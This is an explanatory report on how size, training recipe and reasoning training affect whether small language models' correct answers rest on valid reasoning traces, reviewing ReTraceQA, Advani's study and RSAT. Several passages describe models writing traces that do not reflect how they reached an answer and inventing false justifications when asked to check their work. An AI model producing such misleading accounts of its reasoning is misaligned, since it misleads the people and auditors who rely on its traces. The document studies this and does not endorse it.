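# How model size, training recipe and reasoning training affect end-to-end reliability in small language models

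## Right answers, valid reasoning and the gap between them

A small language model has at most about 10 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets and that determine what text the model produces. Many small models run on a laptop, and the smallest run on a phone. On a question that takes several steps, such as a word problem, the model usually writes out its steps, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. Most benchmarks score only the final answer, which can be right even when the trace is wrong. Researchers have begun to measure how often this happens and whether larger models or different training make it rarer.

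*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives an example in which a model is asked for 15% of 80. The model writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, then writes 80 × 0.2 = 12, and answers 12, which is correct. Advani points out that the rate is wrong, since 15% is 0.15. The multiplication is also wrong, since 80 × 0.2 is 16, and the two errors cancel. A test that checks only the final answer would give full marks. Such cases may be common, since Advani judged the reasoning flawed in 50% to 69% of correct answers, depending on the model.

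### Size, family and architecture

Developers put a model's size in its name, with B for billions of parameters. Small models current in 2026 include Alibaba's Qwen3.5 at 0.8B, 2B and 4B, and Google's Gemma 4 E2B and E4B. *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) uses the three Qwen3.5 models for its experiments.

Parameter counts are less simple than model names suggest. The "E" in E2B stands for "effective", according to Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 model card. The model has 2.3 billion parameters that do most of the computation, and 5.1 billion when its large lookup tables are included. Other models are mixtures of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has about 25 billion parameters and activates 3.8 billion at a time. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, the first open model of its generation, has 35 billion and activates 3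 billion, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a Chinese news report. Such models run nearly as fast as a small model but need as much memory as a large one. Neither of these two is small by total parameters, which is the count that matters here.

Architecture is the layout of a model's computation: the number and width of its layers, how they connect, and whether the model is a mixture of experts or a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A developer can scale one layout up or down. The experimental models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) share a basic design but range from 5 million parameters (6 layers of width 256) to 1 billion (32 layers of width 1,536).

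A model family is a set of models from one developer that usually share a similar design and much of their training. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which tests 41 models from five families, notes that members still differ in important ways, such as size or whether they were trained to follow instructions. Comparing models within a family comes close to a controlled experiment. *Small Is Enough* (2026) compares Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 7B because their vocabulary and design vary less than those of models from different developers, which leaves size as the main difference.

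Comparing models within one family comes close to isolating the effect of size, but other differences remain. In the Gemma 4 family, the 12B model handles images and sound differently from the others, and the two smallest models have extra lookup tables. Comparisons across generations isolate size less well. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on AIME 2026, a high-school mathematics competition, of 37.5% for E2B and 20.8% for the older and larger Gemma 3 27B. Size can't explain the smaller model's higher score. Google changed the training between the two generations, and the newer model also writes out a long reasoning trace before it answers.

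### How training produces a reasoning trace

A training recipe is the data, stages and objectives used to train a model, as distinct from its size and architecture. The usual recipe has four stages, though developers skip some and repeat others.

The first is pretraining, in which the model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. *Bridging the Reasoning Gap in Vietnamese with Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B was pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens, or more than 20,000 for each parameter. This pretraining had three phases, and the second concentrated on science, code and logic. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Bilibili, credits better data and very long training of this kind for the recent progress of models with 1B to 3B parameters.

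A pretrained model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions, so the second stage, instruction tuning, trains it on requests paired with good replies. Bilibili's 1.9B model then also went through preference tuning, which uses pairs of replies to the same request to teach the model to favour the better one. Developers often release both the pretrained version ("base") and the tuned version ("instruct"), and a study that mixes the two compares training recipes as well as model sizes.

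The third is fine-tuning on worked traces, in which the model learns to imitate solutions with their steps written out. These solutions can come from people, from a stronger model (which is called distillation) or from the model itself. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes STaR, an early method of the last kind. The model writes many traces, the developers keep the ones that reached the correct answer, and the model trains on those. That filter would keep the trace about 15% of 80 because its answer is correct.

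In the fourth stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The best-known published recipe, that of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rewarded correct answers and proper formatting but did not directly assess the content of the trace. Puduppully and colleagues point out that this approach, called outcome-only reinforcement learning, encourages traces that help the model reach correct answers but does not require them to be valid derivations. The alternative, process supervision, also rewards or corrects the individual steps. It needs a person, program or other model that can tell good steps from bad ones, and for most subjects such a grader is much harder to find than an answer key.

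The third and fourth stages together make up what the following sections call reasoning training.

### Four measures from one test

Suppose a model takes a test and a grader marks both the final answers and every step. Four numbers come out of it.

- **Answer accuracy (A)** is the share of questions with a correct final answer, whatever the steps look like.
- **End-to-end accuracy (E)** is the share with a correct final answer and no invalid step.
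- **The validity gap (A − E)** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly through flawed reasoning.
- **Conditional validity (E/A)** is the share of the correct answers whose reasoning is valid throughout.

The last two have different denominators, even though they sound like the same measure reversed, and they can change in ways that seem contradictory. In an invented example, a small model and a larger one take the same 100-question test.

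| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (A) | 40 | 80 |
| Correct, with every step valid (E) | 20 | 56 |
| Correct, with a flawed step (A − E) | 20 | 24 |
| Valid share of correct answers (E/A) | 50% | 70% |

Between the two models, the gap grows from 20 points to 24, while conditional validity improves from 50% to 70%. The comparison can therefore be reported as either a decline or an improvement, depending on the measure.

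The gap equals A multiplied by the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning, or A × (1 − E/A). For the small model that is 40 × 0.5 = 20, and for the larger one 80 × 0.3 = 24. The gap grew because the number of correct answers doubled while the flawed share fell from 0.5 to 0.3. With A at 80, the gap would have shrunk only if E/A had passed 75%.

The right measure depends on how the model will be used. A teacher choosing one of the model's correct solutions to show a class should look at E/A, which favors the larger model. A company that runs a fixed batch of questions and checks only the answers needs A − E to count hidden errors, because it will accept 24 correct answers with flawed reasoning from the larger model and 20 from the smaller. It would probably still choose the larger model, which gets far fewer answers wrong. The gap is also a poor guide on its own, since a model that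 gets only 5 of 100 answers right, all with valid steps, has a gap of zero. A study that reports "more reliable reasoning" therefore has to name its measure, and ideally give both A and E so that readers can calculate the others.

Developers' benchmark tables generally report only A, the share of answers that are correct. Gemma 4's score on AIME 2026 rises from 37.5% for E2B to 89.2% for the 31B model, but these scores don't measure whether the reasoning behind the answers is valid.

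Puduppully and colleagues measured both how often answers were right and how often the reasoning was valid. They trained a very small model, with 124 million parameters, on artificial word problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. Every reasoning trace in the training data was valid. No training problem needed more than 15 operations, and they then tested the model on longer problems.

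| Operations needed | A | E | A − E | E/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 0.5 points | 99.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 77.0% | 6.3 points | 92.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 39.7% | 18.3 points | 68.4% |

Here the measures worsen together as the problems move beyond the training range. The model answers fewer of them correctly, and a growing share of its correct answers rests on invalid steps. These results come from one model tested on increasingly hard questions, so they don't show how a larger model would perform.

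The results also depend on how researchers count flaws. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers, distinguishes the average share of valid steps from the share of solutions in which every step is valid. A ten-step trace with one bad step scores 90% on the first measure and zero on the second. E is like the second, but also requires a correct answer. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to grade the traces of Nemotron 3 Super, a larger model, on AIME 2026. Traces that ended in correct answers had an average of 0.99 defects each, but only 0.17 that the panel considered fatal. Counting every defect would therefore give a far lower E than counting only fatal ones. E also depends on whether the grader notices the flaws. The automatic checks in *EngTrace* (2025) caught only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in solutions with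 correct answers.

### Three things that validity is not

Nwadike and colleagues call a trace valid when each step is correct by the rules of its subject and the steps fit with one another and with the conclusion. Validity is a property of the text, so someone can check it without knowing how the model works.

A trace is faithful if the written steps determine the model's answer. The obvious test is to alter a step and see whether the answer changes as it should. A faithful trace can still be invalid, because the model may rely on a false step. The model may also reach its answer by some other route and write a valid derivation that has no influence on it, which makes the trace unfaithful. In the example of 15% of 80, an answer that came from the written multiplication should have been 16, so there is some reason to suspect that the 12 came from elsewhere, though one trace isn't enough to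 establish that.

Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on questions paired with reasoning traces from entirely different problems. It correctly answered 82% of questions within the training range, mostly short ones, without ever writing a valid trace. A model trained to give only the answer scored 88% on the same range, so the mismatched traces seem to have contributed nothing to the first model's accuracy. The researchers don't treat this as a measurement of faithfulness, and they add that a model may reason usefully internally even when the trace it writes is invalid.

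A model's answer can also disagree with its trace. Sometimes the steps lead to one number and the model reports another, or the steps reach no answer at all. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 incorrect traces and found that in 434 of them, the reported number could not be derived from the visible reasoning. Agreement between trace and answer does not make the reasoning valid, however. The trace about 15% of 80 arrives at 12 and the model answers 12, but the reasoning is wrong.

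Giving the same answer to a reworded question is different from both answering correctly and reasoning validly. If the model is asked how much a buyer saves when a shop takes 15% off an 80-dollar coat, it may well answer 12 again, with the same wrong rate and the same wrong product. This would show that the answer is stable but give no evidence that the steps are valid.

### When a flawed step does harm

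A reasonable objection is that a person who wanted 15% of 80 still got the right answer, despite the flawed reasoning. Many flawed steps don't make the answer wrong. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps in a trace depend on one another, finds that most errors play no part in deriving the final answer. Some occur in a line of thought that the model abandons, and others feed into a conclusion that is still correct. Flawed reasoning can more easily lead to a correct answer on multiple-choice questions, because there are only a few options.

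Wrong steps cause problems when somebody relies on them. A student who copies the working learns that 15% is 0.2. Or suppose the next question is 15% of 200, and the model reuses its earlier rate of 0.2. If it multiplies correctly this time, it gets 40 instead of 30. The first answer was right only because a second mistake happened to cancel the first, and there is no reason to expect that to happen again.

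Auditors read traces to find out whether they can trust an output. A careful auditor would catch the wrong rate in this trace, but many errors are harder to see. On the longest problems that Puduppully and colleagues tested, 750 correct answers came with invalid traces, and 384 of those traces passed every check of form and arithmetic. Their errors, mostly steps that used the wrong quantity, showed up only when the traces were compared with the original problem.

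The stakes are highest for agents, programs in which a model takes actions as well as writing text. Advani worries about small models that approve transactions or make medical recommendations. An agent that works out a discount may report the correct 12 dollars to the customer but also save the rate, 0.2, in the shop's records, so that every later order would get 20% off.

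## ReTraceQA: the gap narrows as Llama and Qwen models grow

Commonsense benchmarks test knowledge of everyday facts, such as how to get rid of ice on a sidewalk. The questions need hardly any calculation, so a flawed step is usually a false statement or a bad inference. *ReTraceQA* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven small models on such questions and measured how often the answer was right and how often the whole trace was also valid. The models included three sizes each of Llama and Qwen2.5. In both families, the larger models gave more correct answers, and a larger share of those answers had valid reasoning. The validity gap fell from about 25 points in the smallest models to about 13 in the largest.

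### What the experts marked

The seven instruction-tuned models were Meta's Llama 1B, 3B and 8B; Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B; and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which has about 3.8 billion parameters. The questions came from four existing benchmarks. Three are multiple-choice, and the fourth, StrategyQA, has yes-or-no questions. Each model received a question with its options and an instruction to write out its reasoning before giving a final answer.

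Running seven models on 3,334 questions produced 23,338 traces, too many to check by hand. The researchers kept 2,779, each for a different question, chosen so that every model appeared about equally often and correct and incorrect answers were roughly balanced. Three of the authors, with PhD-level backgrounds in computer science or linguistics, then looked for the first wrong step in each trace. They threw out 358 traces because the question was ambiguous or badly written or its answer key was wrong, which left 2,421. On 100 traces that all three marked independently, they agreed closely (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

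The annotators stopped at the first error because one error makes a trace invalid, and later errors are often just consequences of the first.

The standard is strict because models tend to go through the options one at a time, and a false remark about any of them counts as an error. In the bee question, one model wrote that leaves are the main source of nectar for honey, which is an error even if the model goes on to choose "trees and flowers". Some of the flaws in this dataset therefore concern rejected options and may not have affected the answer.

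Depending on the benchmark, between 14.7% and 24.0% of all traces in the sample had a correct answer but flawed reasoning. The paper's introduction also describes this figure as a share of flawed traces, but the counts in its tables fit only a share of all traces. The percentages are much higher as a share of traces with correct answers.

| Benchmark | Options per question | Correct but flawed, share of all traces | Correct but flawed, share of correct answers |
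|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 14.7% | 26% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 16.3% | 24% |
| QASC | 8 | 16.6% | 31% |
| StrategyQA | 2 | 24.0% | 42% |

The share of all traces also depends on the sampling. The researchers selected the sample so that about 60% of the answers were correct, whereas the models' real scores ranged from 49% to 81%. A sample with more correct answers would probably have contained more correct answers with flawed reasoning, so the 24.0% for StrategyQA is not the validity gap of any particular model.

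### Scoring each model twice

To get figures for each model, the researchers ran a separate test in which all seven models answered the four benchmarks again. The grader was o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, and it scored the responses in two ways. First, it only extracted the final answer for comparison with the answer key, which gives A. Then it received the correct answer and searched the trace for an invalid step. A response passed only if both the answer and the whole trace were right, which gives E. In 87% of cases, o1-mini agreed with the experts on whether a trace was acceptable.

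The table shows averages over the four benchmarks, with E/A calculated from them. Small mismatches come from rounding.

| Model | A | E | A − E | E/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 49.0% | 23.4% | 25.6 points | 48% |
| Llama 3B | 70.2% | 50.8% | 19.4 points | 72% |
| Llama 8B | 76.3% | 63.1% | 13.2 points | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.9% | 36.9% | 24.0 points | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 70.4% | 48.5% | 22.0 points | 69% |
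| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.0% | 67.5% | 13.5 points | 83% |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.2% | 53.4% | 14.8 points | 78% |

All four measures improve with size in both families. From Llama 1B to Llama 8B, answer accuracy rises by 27 points and end-to-end accuracy by 40, so answer accuracy alone understates how much better the larger model is. More than half of Llama 1B's correct answers came with flawed reasoning, compared with about one in six of Llama 8B's.

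Llama's gap shrinks by about 6 points at each step, while Qwen's barely changes between 1.5B and 3B and then drops by more than 8 points at the largest size. The Llama models may differ in training as well as size, since the 1B and 3B models belong to the Llama 3.2 release and the 8B model to Llama 3.1. The shape of the Llama curve is therefore weak evidence of how size affects the gap. The Qwen series is a better test of size because all three models come from one release.

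On StrategyQA, the experts found flaws in 42% of correct answers, and so did the automatic grader, o1-mini, across the seven models. Their figures were also close on OpenBookQA (26% for the experts and 25% for o1-mini) and QASC (31% and 29%). On CommonsenseQA, the experts found flaws in 24% of correct answers and o1-mini in 17%. The larger models look best on this dataset, with gaps of only 2.9 points for Llama 8B and 3.9 for Qwen 7B, but the true gaps are probably somewhat larger because o1-mini found fewer flaws than the experts did.

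### Where the gap does not shrink steadily

The averages hide large differences between benchmarks.

| A − E, in points | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QASC | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 19.9 | 23.4 | 25.5 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3B | 10.4 | 17.0 | 20.5 | 29.5 |
| Llama 8B | 2.9 | 13.4 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.2 | 21.8 | 23.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.4 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 27.1 |
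| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.9 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 21.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.7 | 14.8 | 18.1 | 17.7 |

On OpenBookQA, Qwen's gap rises from 21.8 points at 1.5B to 23.8 at 3B, then falls to 15.6 at 7B. The rise amounts to about 10 of the benchmark's 500 questions, which could be chance. It's safer to conclude that the gap didn't shrink between 1.5B and 3B than that it grew. Conditional validity improved between those sizes, from 65% to 69%, because answer accuracy rose by 15 points. In the experts' marks on OpenBookQA, Molfese and colleagues also found flawed reasoning behind correct answers more often in Qwen 7B than in Qwen 3B, though they had only about 60 traces per model.

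StrategyQA has the widest gaps for six of the seven models. One obvious reason is that its questions are yes-or-no, so random guessing gets half of them right. Llama 1B scored 53.7%, barely above chance, and gave a correct answer with a valid trace on only 20.1% of questions.

On StrategyQA, models can often reach the right answer by luck. Llama 1B failed to give a fully valid solution to 79.9% of the questions but answered 33.6% of all the questions correctly without one, so it was right in 42% of the cases where its reasoning failed. The rate is 39% for Llama 8B, and 40% and 43% for the smallest and largest Qwen models. The larger models have a smaller gap because they failed less often. When they did fail, they were about as likely as the smaller ones to reach the right answer.

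Guessing can't be the whole explanation, however. QASC has eight options, so a blind guess would be right only 12.5% of the time, but the seven models chose the right option on 33% to 46% of the questions for which they had no valid solution. In many of these cases, the model may have chosen the right option because of some association, regardless of what it wrote about the other options.

Other experiments suggest that models rely heavily on the answer options. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the correct option from science questions and made "none of the above" the right answer. Accuracy dropped sharply across the six models, and asking them to reason in writing only partly helped. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers on medical exam questions. The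 larger models led by 10.1 points with the options visible and by 13.4 with them hidden, and the lead grew in all six pairs.

Some of the "smaller" models in that comparison have far more than 10 billion parameters, and the researchers graded only answers. But if the same pattern holds for commonsense questions, the smallest models would lose the most correct answers when the options are hidden. Many of those lost answers would have flawed traces, so the smallest models' validity gap would shrink. Part of the narrowing in ReTraceQA may therefore come from the multiple-choice format, which lets weak models answer correctly more often than their reasoning justifies.

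### Phi-4-mini and the training recipe

Phi-4-mini had lower answer accuracy than either 3B model but higher end-to-end accuracy, meaning it gave more correct answers with valid reasoning. Its conditional validity was 78%, compared with 72% for Llama 3B and 69% for Qwen 3B.

Its gap is smaller than either 3B model's on every benchmark, so the result does not depend on a single one. Its lead in end-to-end accuracy is less consistent, coming mostly from StrategyQA and OpenBookQA. Both 3B models did better on CommonsenseQA.

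Phi-4-mini is slightly larger than the two 3B models, but size seems unlikely to explain much of this, because Phi-4-mini did not also have the highest answer accuracy. The training recipe is a more likely cause, although one model from one family is weak evidence, and its architecture differs too. Recipes can affect answer accuracy this much. For example, Nananukul and Kejriwal found a 24.4-point difference on US medical licensing questions between Qwen 3.5 9B, from 2026, and Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, which are nearly the same size.

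### Does size mainly add knowledge?

A larger model can store more facts. If most invalid steps in commonsense traces are false statements, knowledge alone might explain why larger models have smaller gaps. The experts' error categories give this idea some support.

ReTraceQA sorts each trace's first error into one of three types. A misinterpretation is a failure to understand the question or task, such as choosing option E when there are only four options. A hallucination is a false or unverifiable statement about the world, like the one about leaves and nectar. A reasoning error is a bad inference from correct facts. For example, one trace described ecru as a very light color but concluded that it would not reflect much heat.

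Hallucinations were the most common type of error on all four benchmarks, at 42% of flawed traces on CommonsenseQA, 47% on OpenBookQA, 48% on QASC and 63% on StrategyQA. Reasoning errors accounted for 28% to 35%, and misinterpretations for the rest.

These figures aren't enough to settle the question because they cover all flawed traces, including those that ended in a wrong answer, and the paper does not break them down by model size. They also reflect only the first error in each trace, so a trace with a false fact in step two and a bad inference in step four counts as a hallucination.

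The error types are also hard to tell apart. One trace stated that salt lowers the freezing point of water, "which makes it easier for ice to form". Molfese and colleagues labeled this a hallucination in the first version of the paper. In the revised version of April 2026, they use the same mistake as an example of a reasoning error, because the fact about salt is true and only the conclusion is wrong. Both versions report the same percentages.

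Two studies of answer accuracy suggest that size improves knowledge more than reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested 16 models, from 2B to more than 30B parameters, on 24 benchmarks and found that scores rose more reliably with size on fact-based tests than on reasoning tests. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 27B model had a much higher knowledge score than the smallest model but only a modestly higher reasoning score. The researchers warn that training data and architecture change along with size. They also class CommonsenseQA as mainly a reasoning test, which shows how hard it is to separate the two abilities.

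In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) tried to separate knowledge from reasoning by asking each question twice. The model first had to reply with only a single letter, and they treated its accuracy as a measure of knowledge. It then reasoned in writing before answering, and they credited any improvement to reasoning. They tested Qwen and Llama models of the same sizes as those in ReTraceQA on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

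| Model | Accuracy, immediate answer | Accuracy after reasoning | Right answers that reasoning spoiled | Wrong answers that reasoning fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 53.9% | 50.0% | 32.8% | 29.9% |
| Qwen 3B | 60.9% | 63.0% | 19.7% | 35.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 67.8% | 71.8% | 11.4% | 36.5% |
| Llama 1B | 35.1% | 35.1% | 52.6% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3B | 52.4% | 55.9% | 25.9% | 35.9% |
| Llama 8B | 60.3% | 65.7% | 17.3% | 40.0% |

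Most of the improvement with size is in the accuracy of immediate answers, which supports the knowledge explanation. But the share of right answers that reasoning spoiled may be more relevant to the validity gap. When reasoning in writing, Llama 1B abandoned more than half of the answers it had got right immediately, while Llama 8B abandoned 17%. The share of wrong answers that reasoning fixed rose by much less than the share of spoiled answers fell. So over this range of sizes, the main change is that reasoning spoils fewer right answers.

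Yang and colleagues suggest that larger models bring fewer false facts into their reasoning because they know more, which would fit the hallucinations in ReTraceQA. But their measure of knowledge is rough, because a model can also do some internal inference before it produces a single letter, and in mathematics it probably has to.

There is also evidence that models can make false statements even when they know the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose the scientist who matched a full description, and separately tested them on the individual facts about each candidate. The models still made many wrong choices when they had answered the questions about the relevant facts correctly.

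A more direct test would give the smallest models the relevant facts. Molfese and colleagues gave their annotators supporting facts from the original benchmarks in some cases, but showed the models only the question and its options. If the smallest models' gap fell to 13 points with those facts, missing knowledge would be the likely cause. If it stayed near 25, the main problem would be how the models use what they know.

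### How larger models use constraints

On harder problems, the advantage of larger models may have more to do with method. In *Where Larger Models Excel*, Lin and Huang (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with GPT-OSS-120B, on problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming. Only Qwen3-8B counts as small. The larger model was more accurate in both pairs, by an average of 6.4 points for Qwen3 and 7.4 for GPT-OSS.

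To find out why, Lin and Huang ran every model ten times on each question and kept the questions that the larger model answered correctly at least six more times than the smaller one. This left 115 questions for the Qwen3 pair and 106 for the GPT-OSS pair, both less than 4% of the total. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then compared a correct trace from the larger model with an incorrect trace from the smaller one and listed what the larger model had done better. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 1,824 descriptions for Qwen3 and 1,963 for GPT-OSS, which they grouped by meaning into six clusters per pair.

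The most common theme was "constraint-guided reasoning". The larger models more often worked out which conditions a solution had to meet, then used them to rule out possibilities and check intermediate steps. The smaller models relied more on trial and error. For example, suppose a problem asks for a whole number whose square ends in 7. Trying numbers one by one would never settle the question, but a solver who notices that squares end only in 0, 1, 4, 5, 6 or 9 can conclude that no such number exists.

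The smaller models' mistakes fit this account. Gemini also identified the stage at which each incorrect trace first went wrong, out of five, from reading the problem to writing the answer. Most first errors came when the model turned the problem into mathematical or logical form or carried out the steps. On a given question, the smaller model usually failed at the same stage across runs, which suggests a consistent weakness more than random slips.

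This is weak evidence against the view that size mainly adds knowledge, because the method could hardly have identified knowledge as the reason a larger model won. Gemini was told which trace was correct and asked to describe its advantages as "universal reasoning skills", without details specific to the problem. If the larger model won because it knew a chemical fact, Gemini would probably have left that out or described it as a skill. The accuracy scores are more consistent with a role for knowledge. In both families, the larger model's lead was widest in chemistry, at 11 points for Qwen3 and 17 for GPT-OSS, and chemistry arguably depends more on remembered facts than the other three subjects do.

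The comparison also always paired a correct trace with an incorrect one. A correct and an incorrect trace from the same model might differ in many of the same ways. Comparing such pairs would show how much of the pattern is due to model size and how much to correctness.

Lin and Huang did not check whether the larger models' correct answers had fully valid traces, so their results give A but not E. It is therefore unclear whether better use of constraints narrows the validity gap. On hard inequality problems, larger models produce more correct answers but hardly any more valid solutions.

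## Three model families at the same size, and what architecture explains

Models of about the same size can differ widely in how often their reasoning is valid, as Phi-4-mini's result in ReTraceQA suggested. Advani compared three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found flawed reasoning behind 50.2% of correct answers from Mistral-7B, 55.2% from Llama-3-8B and 69.3% from Qwen-2.5-7B. The differences could come from the models' architecture, their training or the way Advani graded the traces.

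### Advani's three models

Advani took questions from three benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and ARC (multiple-choice science). Each model answered about 300 questions from each benchmark under four prompts, which produced 10,734 traces.

| Correct answers with flawed reasoning | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
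| ARC | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| GSM8K | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| HotpotQA | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
| Average | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% |

Mistral and Llama are nearly level on ARC and HotpotQA, so the difference between their averages comes almost entirely from GSM8K. Qwen has the highest share on all three benchmarks, but its lead over Llama ranges from 3.5 points on GSM8K to 24.4 on HotpotQA. With so few questions per benchmark, a difference of 3 or 4 points could easily be due to chance.

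Advani does not report answer accuracy, so the validity gap can't be calculated from these figures. This matters most for Qwen, which Advani describes as a relatively strong model. If Qwen answered 80 of 100 questions correctly and Mistral answered 50, the reported rates would give each model about 25 correct answers with sound reasoning. Qwen would also have 55 correct answers with flawed reasoning, compared with Mistral's 25, so it would look much worse in the table despite producing as many sound solutions. A stronger model also gets more of the hard questions right, where its reasoning is probably more likely to contain a mistake. Comparing only the questions that all three models answered correctly would remove this problem.

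### The Reasoning Integrity Score

Advani used a measure called the Reasoning Integrity Score to decide which traces were flawed. Other language models score each step 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it is partly flawed and 0 if it is wrong. A trace counts as flawed if the average over all its steps is below 0.8.

Under this rule, whether a mistake causes a trace to fail depends on the trace's length. A four-step trace with one wrong step scores 0.75 and fails, while a ten-step trace with one wrong step scores 0.9 and passes. A ten-step trace with two wrong steps scores exactly 0.8 and also passes. A passing trace can therefore be invalid, so the score does not measure end-to-end validity.

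The effect of length is also erratic. Suppose each step has an independent 10% chance of being wrong and the judges give no partial credit.

| Steps in the trace | Share that fails the 0.8 rule | Share with at least one wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 34% |
| 5 | 8% | 41% |
| 9 | 23% | 61% |
| 10 | 7% | 65% |

The share of invalid traces rises steadily with length, while the share that fails the rule rises and falls irregularly. Advani suggests that Qwen's rate may be high because its longer traces give it more chances to make a mistake. That is possible, but extra steps can also hide a mistake under this rule, and Advani does not report how many steps each model wrote.

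Advani found far more flawed reasoning than Molfese and colleagues did in ReTraceQA, even though Advani's rule forgives some wrong steps and ReTraceQA's is stricter. In ReTraceQA, about 17% of correct answers from both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 8B had flawed reasoning, whereas Advani found Qwen clearly worse than Llama. The two studies used different questions and different Llama releases. But even on ARC, whose science questions resemble some of those in ReTraceQA, Advani's figures are 61.4% for Qwen and 47.0% for Llama.

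The grading may explain part of this. Advani's main text describes three judge models that mark each step 0, 0.5 or 1, with substantial agreement. The appendix names different judges and gives a prompt for a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reference text fully supports the step. If Advani used that prompt, a true statement from the model's own knowledge would fail whenever the reference text didn't contain it. A model that explains more would then lose more marks, which might account for some of Qwen's 83.8% on HotpotQA.

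### Supplied text and self-critique

Three of the four prompts were meant to improve the reasoning. One supplied a reference text with the question, a second asked the model to review its reasoning for flaws after solving the problem, and a third told it to verify each step before going on.

The reference text raised the average score by 0.41 standard deviations, with the largest gains on HotpotQA (0.51 to 0.93, depending on the model), smaller ones on GSM8K (0.23 to 0.43) and almost none on ARC. The requests for self-critique and verification lowered the scores in 78% of cases, by about 0.15 standard deviations on average, with the largest drops for Mistral and Llama.

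Advani acknowledges that the benefit of the reference text is a best case, because the models received exactly the right text and did not have to search for it. On HotpotQA, the text consisted of the sentences that contained the necessary facts. For GSM8K and ARC, Advani calls it a "ground truth decomposition" in the appendix, which suggests a breakdown of the correct solution. A model could copy valid steps from such a text without reasoning any better. If the judges also checked the steps against that text, copying would make a high score even easier to get.

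Advani blames the harm from self-critique on "pseudo-reflection", in which a small model asked to check its work writes something that looks like a check and invents false justifications. Advani's error analysis fits this only loosely. With self-critique, hallucinations rose from 25.2% to 27.2% of flawed steps and calculation errors fell from 60.3% to 56.1%, but hallucinations can make up a larger share of flawed steps without becoming more common. A written review also gives the judges more steps to mark, so a lower average doesn't necessarily mean the original solution got worse.

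### Why comparing families does not isolate architecture

Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B are all dense transformers. Their architectures differ in details such as the number and width of the layers, but their training differs much more. Each developer chose its own pretraining text, instruction tuning and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Any of these could affect the reasoning, and all of them vary at once when the finished models are compared.

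Models with similar layouts can perform very differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 questions on mathematics, science, commonsense and common misconceptions to 16 models from eight families. InternLM-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B each have about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, but they answered 70.6%, 63.1% and 27.9% of the questions correctly. Size and depth can't explain that spread. Some of it may reflect how well the test format suited each model rather than ability, since Qwen-2.5-7B scored 49.4%, below the 55.0% of Qwen's own 1.5B model. Usama and Chang graded only the answers, so their results don't show how validity varies among these models.

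### RSAT: the same extra training for Qwen and Llama

Giving two families the same additional training removes at least one of these differences. *RSAT* (Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, 2026) did this with three Qwen 2.5 and three Llama 3 models, training them to answer questions about tables and to cite the cells that support each reasoning step. The models first learned to imitate worked examples written by Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for giving good answers, citing cells that exist, citing only a few cells per step, and writing steps that the cited cells support. The last of these had the most weight among the citation rewards.

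The researchers call that last property faithfulness. Their scoring program joins the values in the cited cells into one string, and a separate language model, DeBERTa, estimates the probability that this string implies the step. The score is the average over all steps. "Grounding" is a better name for this property because the score doesn't measure whether the written steps determine the answer.

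| Model | Grounding after imitation | Grounding after reinforcement learning | Answer score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.149 | 0.847 | 0.524 |
| Llama 1B | 0.192 | 0.480 | 0.537 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.213 | 0.946 | 0.592 |
| Llama 3B | 0.269 | 0.735 | 0.592 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.234 | 0.977 | 0.619 |
| Llama 8B | 0.288 | 0.972 | 0.647 |

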